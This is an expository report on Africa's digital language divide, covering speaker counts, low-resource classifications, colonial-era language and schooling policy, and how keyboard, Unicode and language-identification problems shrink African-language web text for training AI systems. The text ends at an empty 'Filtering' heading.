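# The digital language divide in Africa: why widely spoken languages lack language technology, and what the counts show

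## What is the digital language divide?

The digital language divide is the difference between languages in what their speakers can read, write and do with digital tools. *Closing the gap* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) describes it as a disparity in digital content, access to that content and technological support. In Africa, the divide does not follow the number of speakers. About 95 million people speak Swahili and about 11 million speak Hungarian, yet in September 2026 the Swahili Wikipedia had some 127,000 articles and the Hungarian Wikipedia had 574,000. The gap is wider on the web as a whole. Common Crawl is a free archive of billions of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train AI systems. Danish has about 5.5 million speakers and accounted for 0.44 per cent of the pages in the archive's September 2025 crawl (Vaughan, 2025, *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*).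 Together, the 29 African languages that Common Crawl's software detected accounted for 0.057 per cent in January 2026, their highest share so far.

Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) compared Dutch and Somali in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. By their figures, Dutch had around 29 million native speakers and Somali had 18 million. Wikipedia had 2 million articles in Dutch and 5,500 in Somali, and two large catalogues of language data listed 69 items containing Dutch and 2 containing Somali. Dutch had 1.6 times as many speakers as Somali but about 360 times as many articles, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by errors in the speaker counts.

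Language technology can help speakers with everyday tasks. In the BBC's *Lost in translation*, Kelebogile Mosime, who grows vegetables in Rustenburg, South Africa, describes asking an app about insects and sick plants in Setswana, her home language. Few African languages have good tools of this kind. Adegoke (2026) reports in *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* that the absence of African languages from large language models (LLMs) has become a major concern for the continent's policymakers. LLMs are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

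### Languages and speakers

Africa has about 2,000 languages, and the exact figure depends on the rule for counting. McCarthy (2015), in *The countries with the most spoken languages*, gave 2,138, from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's living languages. That count required each language to have at least one first-language speaker. Ethnologue's 2026 data follows a looser rule, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026). It includes a language if a community still identifies with it, even when nobody learns it from birth. It also includes foreign languages that have taken root in a country, for instance through compulsory schooling. Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, found 2,271 African languages and dialects in the research papers they reviewed, including Arabic dialects, creoles and sign languages.

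By Ethnologue's 2026 estimates, a handful of these languages have more than 50 million speakers each. The table lists them, with speakers in millions. They include two spoken varieties of Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin, which is an English-based creole.

| Language | First-language speakers | Second-language speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 5 | 116 | 121 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 83 | 35 | 118 |
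| Swahili | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Hausa | 58 | 36 | 94 |
| Amharic | 39 | 39 | 78 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43 | 11 | 54 |
| Yoruba | 48 | 5 | 53 |

Nearly all speakers of Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin are second-language speakers, meaning they learned the language later. Jumping between counts that include and exclude them can greatly change the resources per speaker, such as the number of articles or recorded hours divided by the number of speakers. Hungarian Wikipedia has about 52 articles per thousand speakers. Swahili Wikipedia has 1.3 per thousand if all 95 million speakers count, and about 32 per thousand if only the 4 million first-language speakers do. Hungarian therefore has about 40 times as many articles per speaker by the first count, but less than twice as many by the second. The larger number of speakers is fairer for most purposes, because people who trade or study in Swahili can use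 a Swahili keyboard or chatbot whatever language they spoke first. The choice makes much less difference for Hausa or Yoruba, because most of their speakers grew up speaking them.

Estimates of speaker numbers are rough. Joshi and colleagues used figures of 18 million speakers for Swahili and 22 million for Amharic, and some counts put Nigerian Pidgin at a little over 60 million, about half of Ethnologue's total.

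African states also still make official use of colonial-era languages, the European languages that colonial rule brought, mainly English, French and Portuguese. These dominate official writing and much of schooling, but no firm figure exists for how many Africans speak one of them well. Linguists do not agree on how well someone must speak a second language to count as a speaker of it. In Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, estimates of the number of English speakers range from about 60 million to 125 million, out of some 206 million people, or from under a third to three fifths of the population. Such counts can also include speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, many of whom may not follow a formal English text. Only about 20 million Nigerians, a tenth of the population, are counted as first-language English speakers. None of these figures measures fluency, so the share of Nigerians who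 could comfortably read a contract or a medical leaflet in English is probably well below three fifths.

### What language software needs

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds translation tools, speech recognition, chatbots and other software that handles human language. Most of this software now learns from examples, so developers need text or recordings in a language before they can build much for it.

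Training a large language model (LLM) requires raw text above all, such as the pages of a Hausa news site. To find such pages among billions of others, developers use language identification, which is software that automatically detects what language a text is in. Searching for the word "Hausa" is not enough, because it can turn up English articles about Hausa poetry, and a model needs pages written in Hausa to learn to write the language. A collection of text or speech used to train or study language software is called a corpus. Before training an LLM on a corpus, developers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words.

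Speech recognition needs recordings, normally with transcripts. The BBC reports that the African Next Voices project spent two years recording 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, including Kikuyu, Hausa and isiZulu. The speakers talked about everyday situations in farming, health and education. A $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation funded the work, which gives some idea of what it costs to make up for the lack of material that a widely written language already has on the web.

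Then there are labelled datasets, which are examples that people have marked with the right answer. *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (Adelani, 2022) describes one called MasakhaNER, in which native speakers marked names in news sentences, such as those of people and towns, so that software could learn to pick them out. Adelani built it with Masakhane, a community of researchers working on African languages, and it grew to cover 21 of them. Because marking by hand is expensive, Adelani aimed for small sets of around 2,000 sentences.

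A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to score and compare systems. FLORES-200, for example, contains the same sentences in 200 languages. Researchers have a system translate them and compare its output with a human translation. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 57 of these languages as African, including Afrikaans and several varieties of Arabic. If a language is not in such a benchmark, researchers cannot readily tell whether a new system works in that language.

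Adelani lists a lack of basic tools, including dictionaries, spell-checkers and keyboards, among the reasons African languages lag behind. A Yoruba spell-checker looks up correct forms in a dictionary. A Yoruba keyboard offers the letters ẹ, ọ and ṣ and the tone marks. People typing without one tend to leave the marks off, so words that differ only in their marks look the same in web text. Google's phone keyboard had begun to fill part of this gap, but Adelani still expected many languages to wait years for large amounts of text.

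### The six-class scale of 2020

Joshi and colleagues created a scale for this sort of shortage, and researchers on African languages have used it ever since. They measured each language's unlabelled data by counting Wikipedia pages, and its labelled data by counting entries in the catalogues of two organisations that distribute language datasets, the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association. They counted each dataset as one unit, whatever its size, because sizes are not comparable across tasks. A competitive translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, a question-answering system needs about 100,000 examples, and developers measure speech in hours. They then plotted one count against the other and sorted the world's languages into six groups.

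| Class and name | Data in 2020 | Share of languages | Speakers | Examples from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Almost none | 88.17% | 1.0 billion | Numma-guhooni |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | 8.93% | 1.0 billion | Kabyle |
| 2, Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 0.76% | 300 million | Amharic, Swahili, Zulu |
| 3, Rising Stars | Much raw text, too little labelled data | 1.13% | 1.1 billion | Afrikaans |
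| 4, Underdogs | Very much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | 0.72% | 1.6 billion | None |
| 5, Winners | Plenty of both | 0.28% | 2.5 billion | Arabic, if counted as African |

Alabi and colleagues note that most African languages fell into classes 0, 1 and 2. According to Adelani, every indigenous African language fell between classes 0 and 3, which Adelani treats as low-resource. Swahili and Amharic, which have tens of millions of speakers, were in class 2 with Irish and Maltese, two of the smallest official languages of the European Union. By this measure, all four had about the same amount of data.

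The scale is now best read as a historical record. Joshi and colleagues used only the two catalogues because these held standardised data of known quality, and they knowingly left out other repositories. A dataset that researchers put online for free, as Adelani did with MasakhaNER, may never enter either catalogue. Much of the work on African languages has also appeared since 2020. The count also ignores the size of a dataset, so 2,000 labelled sentences add as much to a language's total as 2 million would. These limits don't cast doubt on the broad picture, in which seven languages had plenty of everything and more than two thousand had next to nothing, but they make a class number a poor guide to what a particular African language has today.

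### The dispute over "low-resource"

A more basic objection is that the scale measures only data. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, collected 868 papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract, read a random sample of 150 that dealt with actual languages, and found no agreement on what the term meant. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8 per cent, but other papers cited a lack of money, trained linguists, computing power or devices on which people could write the language. One paper on Amharic cited a shortage of both expert researchers and annotated data.

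Nigatu and colleagues sort these meanings under four headings. Socio-political conditions cover money, history, and whether governments, schools and media use the language. Resources are the people who speak or study the language and their access to digital devices. Artifacts are the things people make from those resources, such as grammars, datasets and software. Agency is the say that speakers have in which tools get built, and it matters under the other three headings too. On this account, political and economic conditions limit the people and devices available, which in turn limits the data.

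Nigatu and colleagues compare pairs of languages that share a class but differ in most other ways. Numma-guhooni in Kenya and Warlpiri in Australia were both in class 0. (Joshi and colleagues called Numma-guhooni Dahalo, the usual outside name, which Nigatu and colleagues avoid because there is evidence that it is derogatory.) Warlpiri has four times as many speakers, is still learned by children and has some digital content, while Numma-guhooni is endangered and its younger speakers are moving to Swahili. IsiZulu and Konkani, an Indian language, were both in class 2, but isiZulu has about six times as many speakers and is the most common first language in South Africa, while Konkani is losing speakers to larger neighbours. A new corpus would affect each of these languages differently, and it might do little for Numma-guhooni unless children also learn the language. Nigatu and colleagues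 propose naming exactly what a language lacks. A language might be "expert-constrained", "politically-disadvantaged" or "low-affluence", which is measured by multiplying the number of native speakers in a country by that country's national product per head.

The objection is sound for remedies, but a definition that includes poverty and political weakness leaves no way to ask whether they cause the lack of data. The narrower sense is therefore more useful here: a low-resource language is one with little data and few tools for NLP, however many people speak it. Evidence can then show whether a lack of money, expertise or political standing is a cause.

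### Which languages count as African

In this report, an African language is one native to Africa, such as Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba, Somali or Zulu. This definition excludes Arabic, Afrikaans, and the pidgins and creoles, and any total needs a note on whether it includes them. Other definitions are also reasonable. Arabic came from the Arabian Peninsula more than a thousand years ago, and tens of millions of Africans grow up speaking it. Afrikaans developed in southern Africa from the Dutch of European settlers. Nigerian Pidgin developed on the West African coast and takes most of its vocabulary from English, but its speakers are overwhelmingly African. Adelani lists Arabic among the Asian languages, while Azime and colleagues count Arabic dialects, Afrikaans and Nigerian Pidgin as African.

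The choice of definition changes the results because the borderline languages tend to have the most text. Azime and colleagues found that 53 of the 341 active editions of Wikipedia were in African languages, and that together these held less than 5 per cent of all articles. Egyptian Arabic ranked first in that group and Afrikaans second, ahead of Swahili, although Afrikaans has only about 7 million speakers. Without Arabic and Afrikaans, Swahili would rank first and the combined share would be even smaller. They also assessed quality, rating 15 African languages "fully ready" for inclusion in tests of AI safety. The narrower definition excludes three of these, Egyptian Arabic, Afrikaans and Nigerian Pidgin, leaving 12.

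## How did colonial-era languages come to dominate writing and schooling in Africa?

Some African languages had a written literature long before European rule. Ethiopia had its own script. People wrote Wolof and Yoruba in Ajami, the Arabic script adapted to African languages, and Swahili and Malagasy writers used Arabic letters for poetry and history, as the historian Derek Peterson describes in *Vernacular Language and Political Imagination*. During the nineteenth century, missionaries put these languages into Latin letters, along with many that had never been written. Colonial governments kept English, French or Portuguese for higher schooling and official business, and most independent governments kept this arrangement. African languages reached print early, but largely in Bibles, first readers and collections of folklore, while laws, science and government records were written in European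 languages.

### Missionary alphabets and printing

Protestant missionaries had a religious reason to write African languages down. The Church of England's articles of 1562 condemned worship in a language the people did not understand, and missionaries had to settle on a spelling, a vocabulary and a grammar before they could print a Bible in Ewe or Gogo. In 1855 the Egyptologist Richard Lepsius published a standard alphabet for writing such languages. It used Latin letters, with added marks for sounds that European languages lack. Several large mission societies endorsed it, and within five years writers had used it for 14 African languages, including Hausa, Maasai and Zulu.

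Lepsius also wanted to displace other scripts because he thought Arabic and Chinese letters cut their readers off from European civilisation. Ludwig Krapf, who published the first Swahili grammar in 1850, feared that Arabic letters would help Islam spread. He considered the Ethiopian script before choosing the Latin one. The missionary Samuel Ajayi Crowther published a Yoruba vocabulary in Latin letters in 1843, and later Yoruba writing followed his example. People who could read only the older manuscripts had to learn the Latin alphabet to read the new books.

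The work on Gogo, a language of what is now central Tanzania, shows how a written standard came about. In 1881 the missionary J. T. Last listed English words alphabetically in a notebook and wrote the Gogo equivalents beside them. Missionaries had translated the Gospels by 1894 and had a grammar ready to print by 1900. In 1904 another missionary, T. O. Westgate, sat the first written examination in Gogo and scored six out of a hundred in translation. Westgate blamed mistakes in the dictionary, but the examiners replied that his teachers were not "pure Wagogo".

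Peterson points out that there had been no single form of Gogo for the dictionary to record. Missionaries usually took the speech around their own station as the standard, and other varieties were then treated as dialects. Standard Xhosa was based on speech near the Lovedale mission, and standard Ewe on speech along the coast. In western Kenya, a committee formed in 1940 to devise one written language, Luhya, for a group of related Bantu languages. Speakers of Bukusu, one of those languages, set up a rival committee and complained in 1953 that Luhya words were found only "in the classroom's cupboard". They asked for their own grammar and vocabulary. Peterson argues that attempts to merge languages repeatedly led to such demands, and each new standard needed its own primers and dictionaries for a smaller readership.

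Swahili, the most likely common language for eastern Africa, met similar resistance. A committee in Dar es Salaam began standardizing its spelling in 1925, choosing *heshima* over *hishima* for "respect", for example. In 1927 the British government proposed teaching in Swahili in schools across the region. Contributors to a Kikuyu journal in Kenya warned readers that they would turn into Swahilis, and many Ugandans wanted Luganda or English instead. English spread partly because some Africans preferred it to an African language that wasn't their own.

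Europeans dominated the language committees, which set the spelling, ran essay competitions and paid for approved books. Many African writers still adopted the new standards enthusiastically, because print let them address all the speakers of a language at once. In most African languages, the earliest books by African authors were collections of proverbs, folk tales or praise poems, a narrower range than was appearing in English or French. Peterson's explanation is that these authors were Christian converts from mission schools who feared that the old customs would die with their parents' generation.

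### French and British schools

Schools widened the difference between the two kinds of writing. *State-Building and Multilingual Education in Africa* (Albaugh, 2014) describes a sharp contrast between the two largest colonial powers. British policy favoured teaching young children in a local language and switching to English in the later primary grades, while French administrators insisted on French from the first day. British colonies therefore needed at least some primers in local languages and some teachers who could write them. French colonies needed neither. In both systems, anyone who stayed at school long enough to become a clerk or a teacher finished their schooling in the European language.

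The contrast was less clear in practice. The dissertation *French colonial education. The empire of language, 1830–1944* concludes that French administrators followed different language policies in different territories, and that their efforts to spread French were limited and kept changing. Belgium, too, kept African languages in some primary schools.

The effects were still visible at independence. By Albaugh's count, 19 of 49 African states then used local languages in primary education. Albaugh writes that virtually all of these were former British colonies, although the list also includes Burundi, Rwanda and what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all formerly under Belgian rule. The pattern had barely changed by 1988, when the World Bank found African languages in the schools of 13 of 15 former British colonies and 4 of 15 former French ones.

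### The choice of official languages at independence

New governments had practical reasons to want one language for the whole country. In *Language repertoires and state construction in Africa*, the political scientist David Laitin calls this interest "language rationalization". Courts can apply the law more uniformly if they record their decisions in a common language. Tax collectors can check merchants' accounts more easily, and officials can send out regulations without translating them. In Nigeria, with more than 400 speech communities, a government that picked one African language would have given its speakers an advantage over everyone else, a problem that English seemed to avoid.

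Tanzania could choose Swahili because conditions there were unusual. Traders had already carried the language across the country, and both German and British officials had governed in it. Swahili is close in structure to the Bantu languages that most Tanzanians speak. No language group made up more than a tenth of the population, and nobody saw the small group of native Swahili speakers as a political threat. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, also cared enough about the language to translate *Julius Caesar* into it.

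Laitin writes that in most other new states the colonial language was apparently the only one that could serve as a common language, but later figures make this doubtful. Ouane and Glanz (2010) report in a brief for UNESCO, *Why and how Africa should invest in African languages and multilingual education*, that 48 per cent of sub-Saharan countries have an African language that more than half the population speaks as a mother tongue. The share rises to 67 per cent when second-language speakers are included. They estimate that in most African countries only 10 to 15 per cent of the population is fluent in the international languages that schools use. That is far below the estimates of English speakers in Nigeria, which include people with much weaker English. African languages may have spread since the 1960s, so these figures do not settle what was possible at independence, but they suggest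 that the colonial language was mainly a common language for officials.

Albaugh instead explains the outcome by what rulers needed from their populations. European rulers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries pushed a standard language because they needed soldiers and taxes from the whole population. African leaders after independence faced little threat of invasion and could live on trade taxes, commodity sales and foreign aid. They had less need to reach every citizen, so they kept the language policy they had inherited. This fits the low fluency figures, since a government determined to create a nation of French speakers would presumably have taught French to more people. But a government that wanted to do so and could not pay for the schools would have left much the same result.

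In *Elite closure as a powerful strategy*, the linguist Carol Myers-Scotton (1993) applied the term "elite closure" to the use of language to keep other people out of power. If examinations, courts and ministries work in French, people who already know French well can enter public life and the rest mostly cannot. They can then pass this advantage on to their children by speaking French at home or paying for better schooling. Colonial schools had trained many of the people who took over the new states, so those who decided language policy also stood to lose most from changing it. The exclusion is easy to see where perhaps one adult in eight is fluent in the official language, but it is much harder to show that leaders intended it, because Albaugh's indifferent rulers would have produced the same exclusion by doing nothing.

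### The arguments for keeping European languages

Governments and parents gave several reasons for keeping English, French or Portuguese, and Ouane and Glanz list the main ones in order to rebut them.

The political argument for using a European language was that it belonged to no ethnic group, whereas teaching in many languages would divide the nation. Ouane and Glanz, drawing on the United Nations' *Human Development Report 2004*, reply that such conflicts usually arise from economic inequality and struggles for power, and that leaders use cultural identity to inflame them. They add that no language is neutral, because none exists apart from the community that speaks it. Their reply is reasonable, but it does not help a minister decide which languages to teach. The dispute over Luhya shows that this decision can be contentious even among closely related languages.

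Parents worried more about jobs. An African education minister recalled a villager saying that a child gets on in life through English, because "we are expected to pass examinations in English". Ouane and Glanz answer that formal employment accounts for only about 10 per cent of the labour force, and that people in the much larger informal economy do business mostly in African languages. This is unlikely to persuade a parent who wants the child to get one of the few formal jobs, and that parent is right to ask for English as long as examinations and employers require it.

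Children may learn English or French more successfully if they first learn to read in a language they know. Rouabah (2026), in *Algeria's Tamazight Policy and the challenge of home-language instruction in Africa*, reports that African programmes built on the home language consistently produce better results than those using a language the pupils do not speak. Albaugh is more cautious. The best-known experiment, at Ife in Nigeria from 1970 to 1976, taught children in their own language through six years of primary school, and they did well. But they also had better-prepared teachers, new materials and extra attention, any of which could account for the result. Researchers in Kenya who compared mother-tongue classes with English-only classes were unconvinced that the mother-tongue classes did better. Educators broadly agree that starting in the home language helps, but how much it helps remains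 uncertain.

The choices researchers offer parents also affect how much opposition to mother-tongue teaching they find. Parents asked to choose between the mother tongue and the official language often pick the official one. When teaching in both is an option, most choose both, according to Ouane and Glanz. In eight Ugandan districts, teachers and fourth-year pupils who could choose the language of a reading and arithmetic test chose the local language, in both towns and rural areas.

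Cost was the most concrete objection. Each additional language needs textbooks, trained teachers and sometimes a spelling system, and small languages mean small print runs. Ouane and Glanz cite several estimates:

- In South Africa, developing nine African languages for use up to the end of secondary school cost about $550,000, which excludes the much larger cost of running the schools.
- Niger planned for $4 million of trials and $100 million to bring ten national languages into all schools over ten years. Five of the ten had never had a place in formal education.
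- In Mali, the World Bank found in 2005 that six years of primary school cost 27 per cent more per pupil in French-only programmes than in mother-tongue ones, mainly because more children repeated years or dropped out.

The Malian figure is the strongest evidence against the objection, but the savings come only after a government has paid for the books and training. None of these estimates covers a country with hundreds of languages. The closest precedent is a Nigerian project that began in 1970 and produced cheap primers in all 28 languages of one state, but only for the first year of school.

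People also believed that African languages lacked the vocabulary for science and higher education. Ouane and Glanz reply that languages acquire vocabulary as people use them, and give the example of a professor in Mali who teaches physics and chemistry in Bamana.

### Who learns in a language they speak at home?

After 1990 the difference between former French and British colonies began to shrink. Fourteen of 18 former French territories introduced local languages into their schools or used them more, and Albaugh counted 38 of 49 African states (78 per cent) using them by 2010. Ayo Bamgbose, a Nigerian linguist whom Albaugh quotes, credited the rise to decades of advocacy by UNESCO. Albaugh doubts this because a worldwide change of opinion should have affected French-speaking and English-speaking countries alike, but the rise was concentrated in French-speaking countries, while use in English-speaking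 ones both rose and fell.

Albaugh instead points to a group of scholars who convinced French foreign-policy officials that children learn French better if they start in a local language. France then began to support such teaching. Linguists and charities had meanwhile developed written forms for many more languages, which they could offer to governments with failing schools. The French development agency, AFD, says that one such programme, ELAN, has benefited more than 12 million pupils and offers teaching in 46 languages. The pupil count does not measure how much of each pupil's schooling is in an African language.

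Counts of countries that use local languages in school overstate how much has changed for pupils. Albaugh scores each country from 0 to 10 by multiplying two numbers. The first, from 0 to 5, rises with the share of local languages that schools use, and the second, from 1 to 2, rises with how extensively they use them. Even the use of classical Arabic earns a point, and a country that tries out a single minority language in a few experimental schools scores 2 × 1 = 2, so it counts as using local languages.

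Rouabah reports that 31 African countries, or 57 per cent, have adopted schooling that starts in a child's first language and later switches to a second. Of these, 23 require the switch before Grade 5. About 80 per cent still teach local languages as subjects afterwards, but pupils no longer learn mathematics or science in them.

Only one in five African children learns in the home language, according to the World Education Blog (2022), which reports on UNESCO's monitoring of education. UN News (2022), reporting on the same research, put the share at no more than a third in 16 of 22 countries. The World Bank's *Teaching young children in the language they speak at home is essential* (2021) estimates that 37 per cent of pupils in low- and middle-income countries worldwide have to learn in another language, compared with about 80 per cent in Africa based on the one-in-five figure. Some of these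 African children study in Arabic or a larger African language, so the 80 per cent does not measure the reach of European languages alone.

African languages become rarer at higher levels of education. Ouane and Glanz report that these languages make up 70 to 75 per cent of the languages of instruction in nursery and early primary school, 25 per cent in secondary school and 5 per cent in higher education. Because these are shares of languages rather than pupils, a language with a few hundred pupils counts as much as English. African languages' share of teaching is therefore probably much smaller.

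### Legal status and actual use

Official recognition of a language doesn't reliably show whether people can read it. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) compiled counts of recognised languages from Ethnologue in *Where Are We?*, an evaluation of LLMs in African languages.

| Country | Indigenous languages | Recognised | Status as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 512 | 3 | Regional |
| Tanzania | 118 | 1 | Official, alongside English |
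| Ghana | 73 | 10 | Institutional |
| Kenya | 61 | 12 | Official |
| South Africa | 20 | 12 | Institutional |

The rows are not comparable, because a regional language in Nigeria has a different standing from a national official language in Tanzania. Kenya's constitution names only Swahili and English as official languages, so the country's figure of 12 must include weaker kinds of recognition. South Africa's 12 matches its number of official languages, which include English and Afrikaans, so the 12 are probably not all indigenous. The Nigerian row is the clearest, showing that more than 500 languages there have no recognition even at regional level.

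Tamazight, the Berber language that millions of Algerians speak in several regional varieties, became a national language in 2002 and an official one in 2016, but it still has little place in schools. Rouabah found that primary schools offer it only as an optional subject from Grade 4, for a few hours a week, and that no school teaches other subjects in it. Most Tamazight teachers have been trained only in short courses, often in the summer. The school version mixes regional varieties and new words, so it is nobody's home language, and supporters disagree over whether to write it in Latin, Arabic or the ancestral Tifinagh letters. Replacing a European language in the classroom does not necessarily help a country's smaller languages, because another dominant language can take its place, as Modern Standard Arabic has in Algeria.

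South Africa has gone further in law. Its 1996 constitution requires the state to take practical steps to raise the status and use of indigenous languages, and gives students the right to learn in the official language of their choice where that is reasonably practicable. English still dominates government and higher education (Harun, 2026, *African languages in the digital AI era*). Two of the leading court cases on the right to choose concerned Afrikaans. In 2017 the Constitutional Court allowed the University of the Free State to teach mainly in English, and in 2021 it ruled that the University of South Africa had acted unlawfully in dropping Afrikaans altogether. In the court's view, universities must weigh the right against inclusion and limited resources, which leaves them considerable room to keep using English.

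The African Union also gives Swahili official status, but Adebara and colleagues reported in 2025 that its website and official documents remained in English and French. They gave no count of documents by language, so their remark does not show how much, if anything, the organisation publishes in Swahili.

Of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, Ouane and Glanz count at least 56 used in administration, 63 in the courts, 66 in written business communication and 242 in the mass media. These counts don't measure how much each language is used. Hausa would count as a court language whether a court heard an occasional witness in it or wrote all its judgments in it.

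### Books, newspapers and the first computers

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of Africa's books or newspapers in African languages, but the available evidence suggests that it is small. Ouane and Glanz report that textbooks make up 95 per cent of the books published in Africa, so the language of schooling largely determines the language of publishing. More than half of African countries provide no textbooks in children's home languages, according to BusinessGhana's *Only 1 in 10 children in Africa complete primary school*, a news report on a 2025 survey of the continent's schools. The Association for the Development of Education in Africa (ADEA) adds that existing textbooks are often out of date and in the wrong language.

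Publishers have trouble covering the cost of printing in African languages. In Namibia, Gamsberg Macmillan uses profits from better-selling titles to pay for books in small languages. The Senegalese organisation ARED sells books in African languages for one to three dollars, but only because its charitable work covers the cost of developing them. Adebara and colleagues note that major newspapers appear mostly in English, French and Portuguese. African languages are more common on radio and television, although European languages tend to dominate national broadcasts, especially political news.

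Audiences will pay for work in African languages when they do not have to read it. In 2006, about 56 per cent of the films made in Nigeria, which then had the world's second-largest film industry, were in African languages (31 per cent in Yoruba and 24 per cent in Hausa), and 44 per cent were in English. Little of the African-language dialogue became text that developers could later use to train language software.

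Donald Osborn, who worked on computing in African languages, described the resulting deadlock in *African Languages and Information and Communication Technologies* (2006). Some aid officials saw no point in printing books in African languages because few people could read them, while others saw no point in teaching people to read those languages because there was so little to read. Computers and the internet then arrived in European languages, much as formal schools had a century earlier. The first African users tended to be educated people in towns who already read English or French, so software companies and website owners saw little demand for other languages. One development expert in Senegal sincerely asked Osborn why someone who could read French would want to use an African language.

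## How does scarce text turn into weak AI tools?

A chatbot can learn from a Hausa news article only if a crawler finds the page, software recognises the language, filters keep the page and developers include Hausa in the training text. Pages drop out at each stage, and some lose information even earlier, while the writer is typing. African languages lose more than English does because much of the software involved was itself trained on text, with little of it in African languages.

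### Keyboards and spelling

Hausa has several letters that English lacks, including ɓ, ɗ and ƙ, but many writers type plain b, d and k instead. This turns *ƙasa* ("land") into *kasa* ("to fail"). *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) says that people can easily read past such substitutions, and missing or extra spaces, but that these errors are a serious problem for language software. Niger and Nigeria also follow different spelling standards, according to *Text Normalization for Low-Resource Languages of Africa* (2021), so the same word can have more than one correct spelling.

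Yoruba is harder to type because its spelling marks tone as well as certain vowels. *Ọwọ́* means "hand", *ọwọ̀* means "broom" and *ọ̀wọ̀* means "respect". Without the marks, all three are written *owo*. Adelani notes that even some of the BBC's online articles leave the marks off.

Part of the problem is Unicode, the standard that assigns numeric codes to characters. It has single codes for ọ and ó, but none for ọ́. *Yorùbá in Unicode* (Túbòsún, 2026) identifies four such letters (ọ́, ọ̀, ẹ́ and ẹ̀), which software has to build from a dotted vowel and a separate tone mark. The two parts can separate when a document moves between programs. In the printed version of an article Túbòsún wrote for Nigeria's *Guardian* in 2018, boxes and stray characters replaced all the tone-marked vowels.

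Vietnamese has similar letters, such as ộ, but these received single codes before Unicode froze its rules for combining characters. The Unicode Consortium now refuses to add more such codes because a change could disrupt existing text. Osborn and two colleagues argued in 2008 that Unicode already covered African languages written in Latin letters, and that the remaining faults lay in fonts and older operating systems. Túbòsún replies that correctly encoded text still breaks in transfer and in search. A search for "Kólá Túbòsún" returns different results from one for "Kola Tubosun".

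Some writers have invented spellings based on English sounds. On Facebook, Túbòsún found the name Ọláwálé written as Horlarwahley and Adébáyọ̀ as Adeybaryor. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019), by Google's keyboard team, describes similar inventions in other languages, such as Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits. Túbòsún adds that people in some West African communities write notes by hand and send photographs of them through chat apps, so a crawler that collects text will never pick up these notes.

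Phone keyboards and a free computer program for Yoruba have made typing much easier since the early 2000s, as Túbòsún acknowledges. Software can also repair some text afterwards. *Yo-ByT5* (2026) presents a model that restores tone marks and dots to unmarked Yoruba, although any such model must guess from context which word the writer meant. For Hausa, the 2025 paper's team generated more than 400,000 pairs of faulty and correct text and trained models to correct the errors.

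### Finding and recognising the page

Some of the African-language text missing from web crawls is already online. Crawlers find pages largely by following links, so they can miss a site that few others link to. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), by Data Science for Social Impact, a research group at the University of Pretoria, reports that Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl gained 343,000 African-language pages after volunteers gave it addresses to start from.

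Software then labels each page in the archive by language. If it labels a Hausa page as Arabic, or a Chichewa forum post as English, developers looking for Hausa or Chichewa text will not find it.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested how often detectors make such mistakes on real web text. The team took documents from two Common Crawl crawls and an older web corpus, and asked more than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, to highlight the parts written in a language they knew. This produced 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages and dialects. Because the team used existing detectors to find the documents, the test leaves out text that none of those detectors had recognised, so it probably makes detectors look better than they are.

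Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was much worse at identifying African languages than GlotLID, a dedicated language detector. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector finds most of a language's text and rarely applies the label to anything else. On the African languages, GlotLID scored 90.6 and GPT-5 scored 66.6. On 76 languages that most detectors cover, GlotLID scored 93.5 and GPT-5 scored 91.8. Data Science for Social Impact reports that the largest general-purpose AI models score about 24 points below dedicated detectors on CommonLID, but the gap in the paper is specifically for African languages and comes from a sample of 15,000 lines that combined CommonLID with five other test sets. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed, but dedicated detectors would still be far cheaper to run on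 billions of pages.

Language detectors score much lower on web text. AfroLID, a detector built for 517 African languages, scored 67.9 on the clean, professionally translated sentences of FLORES+, an updated version of FLORES-200, but 43.5 on the web text of CommonLID. GlotLID, which covers languages worldwide, fell from 96.5 to 68.6. The two tests contain different languages, which may account for some of the drop, but the detectors' training text also differs from web text. For most smaller languages, the main text available for training is religious, often a Bible translation, because missionaries printed Bibles in many of these languages before much else was written in them. Detectors trained on this text then have to identify the language of football reports and online comments.

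Even a good language detector can produce a poor corpus when a language is rare. Suppose that 1,000 pages out of 10 million are in Hausa. Averaged across the African languages in the combined sample, GlotLID wrongly gave a language's label to 0.05 per cent of the lines in other languages. At that rate, it would mislabel about 5,000 pages as Hausa. Even if it found every genuine Hausa page, five out of six pages in the resulting corpus would be in another language. At its rate of 0.29 per cent, GPT-5 would mislabel about 29,000. The same number of errors would hardly matter among millions of English pages.

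GlotLID mislabelled an Uzbek line about birthday text messages as Hausa, and a French line about Calvin Klein websites as Northern Sotho.

*Quality at a glance*, a 2022 audit by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues of multilingual datasets collected from the web, had already found the same problem. As Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recount, the audit found that many large datasets had inaccurate language labels, which harmed the models trained on them. The creators of some widely used collections had never checked the labels by hand. The audit doesn't measure the accuracy of today's corpora, but it showed that a corpus labelled Yoruba or Zulu needs checking by someone who reads the language.

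### Filtering

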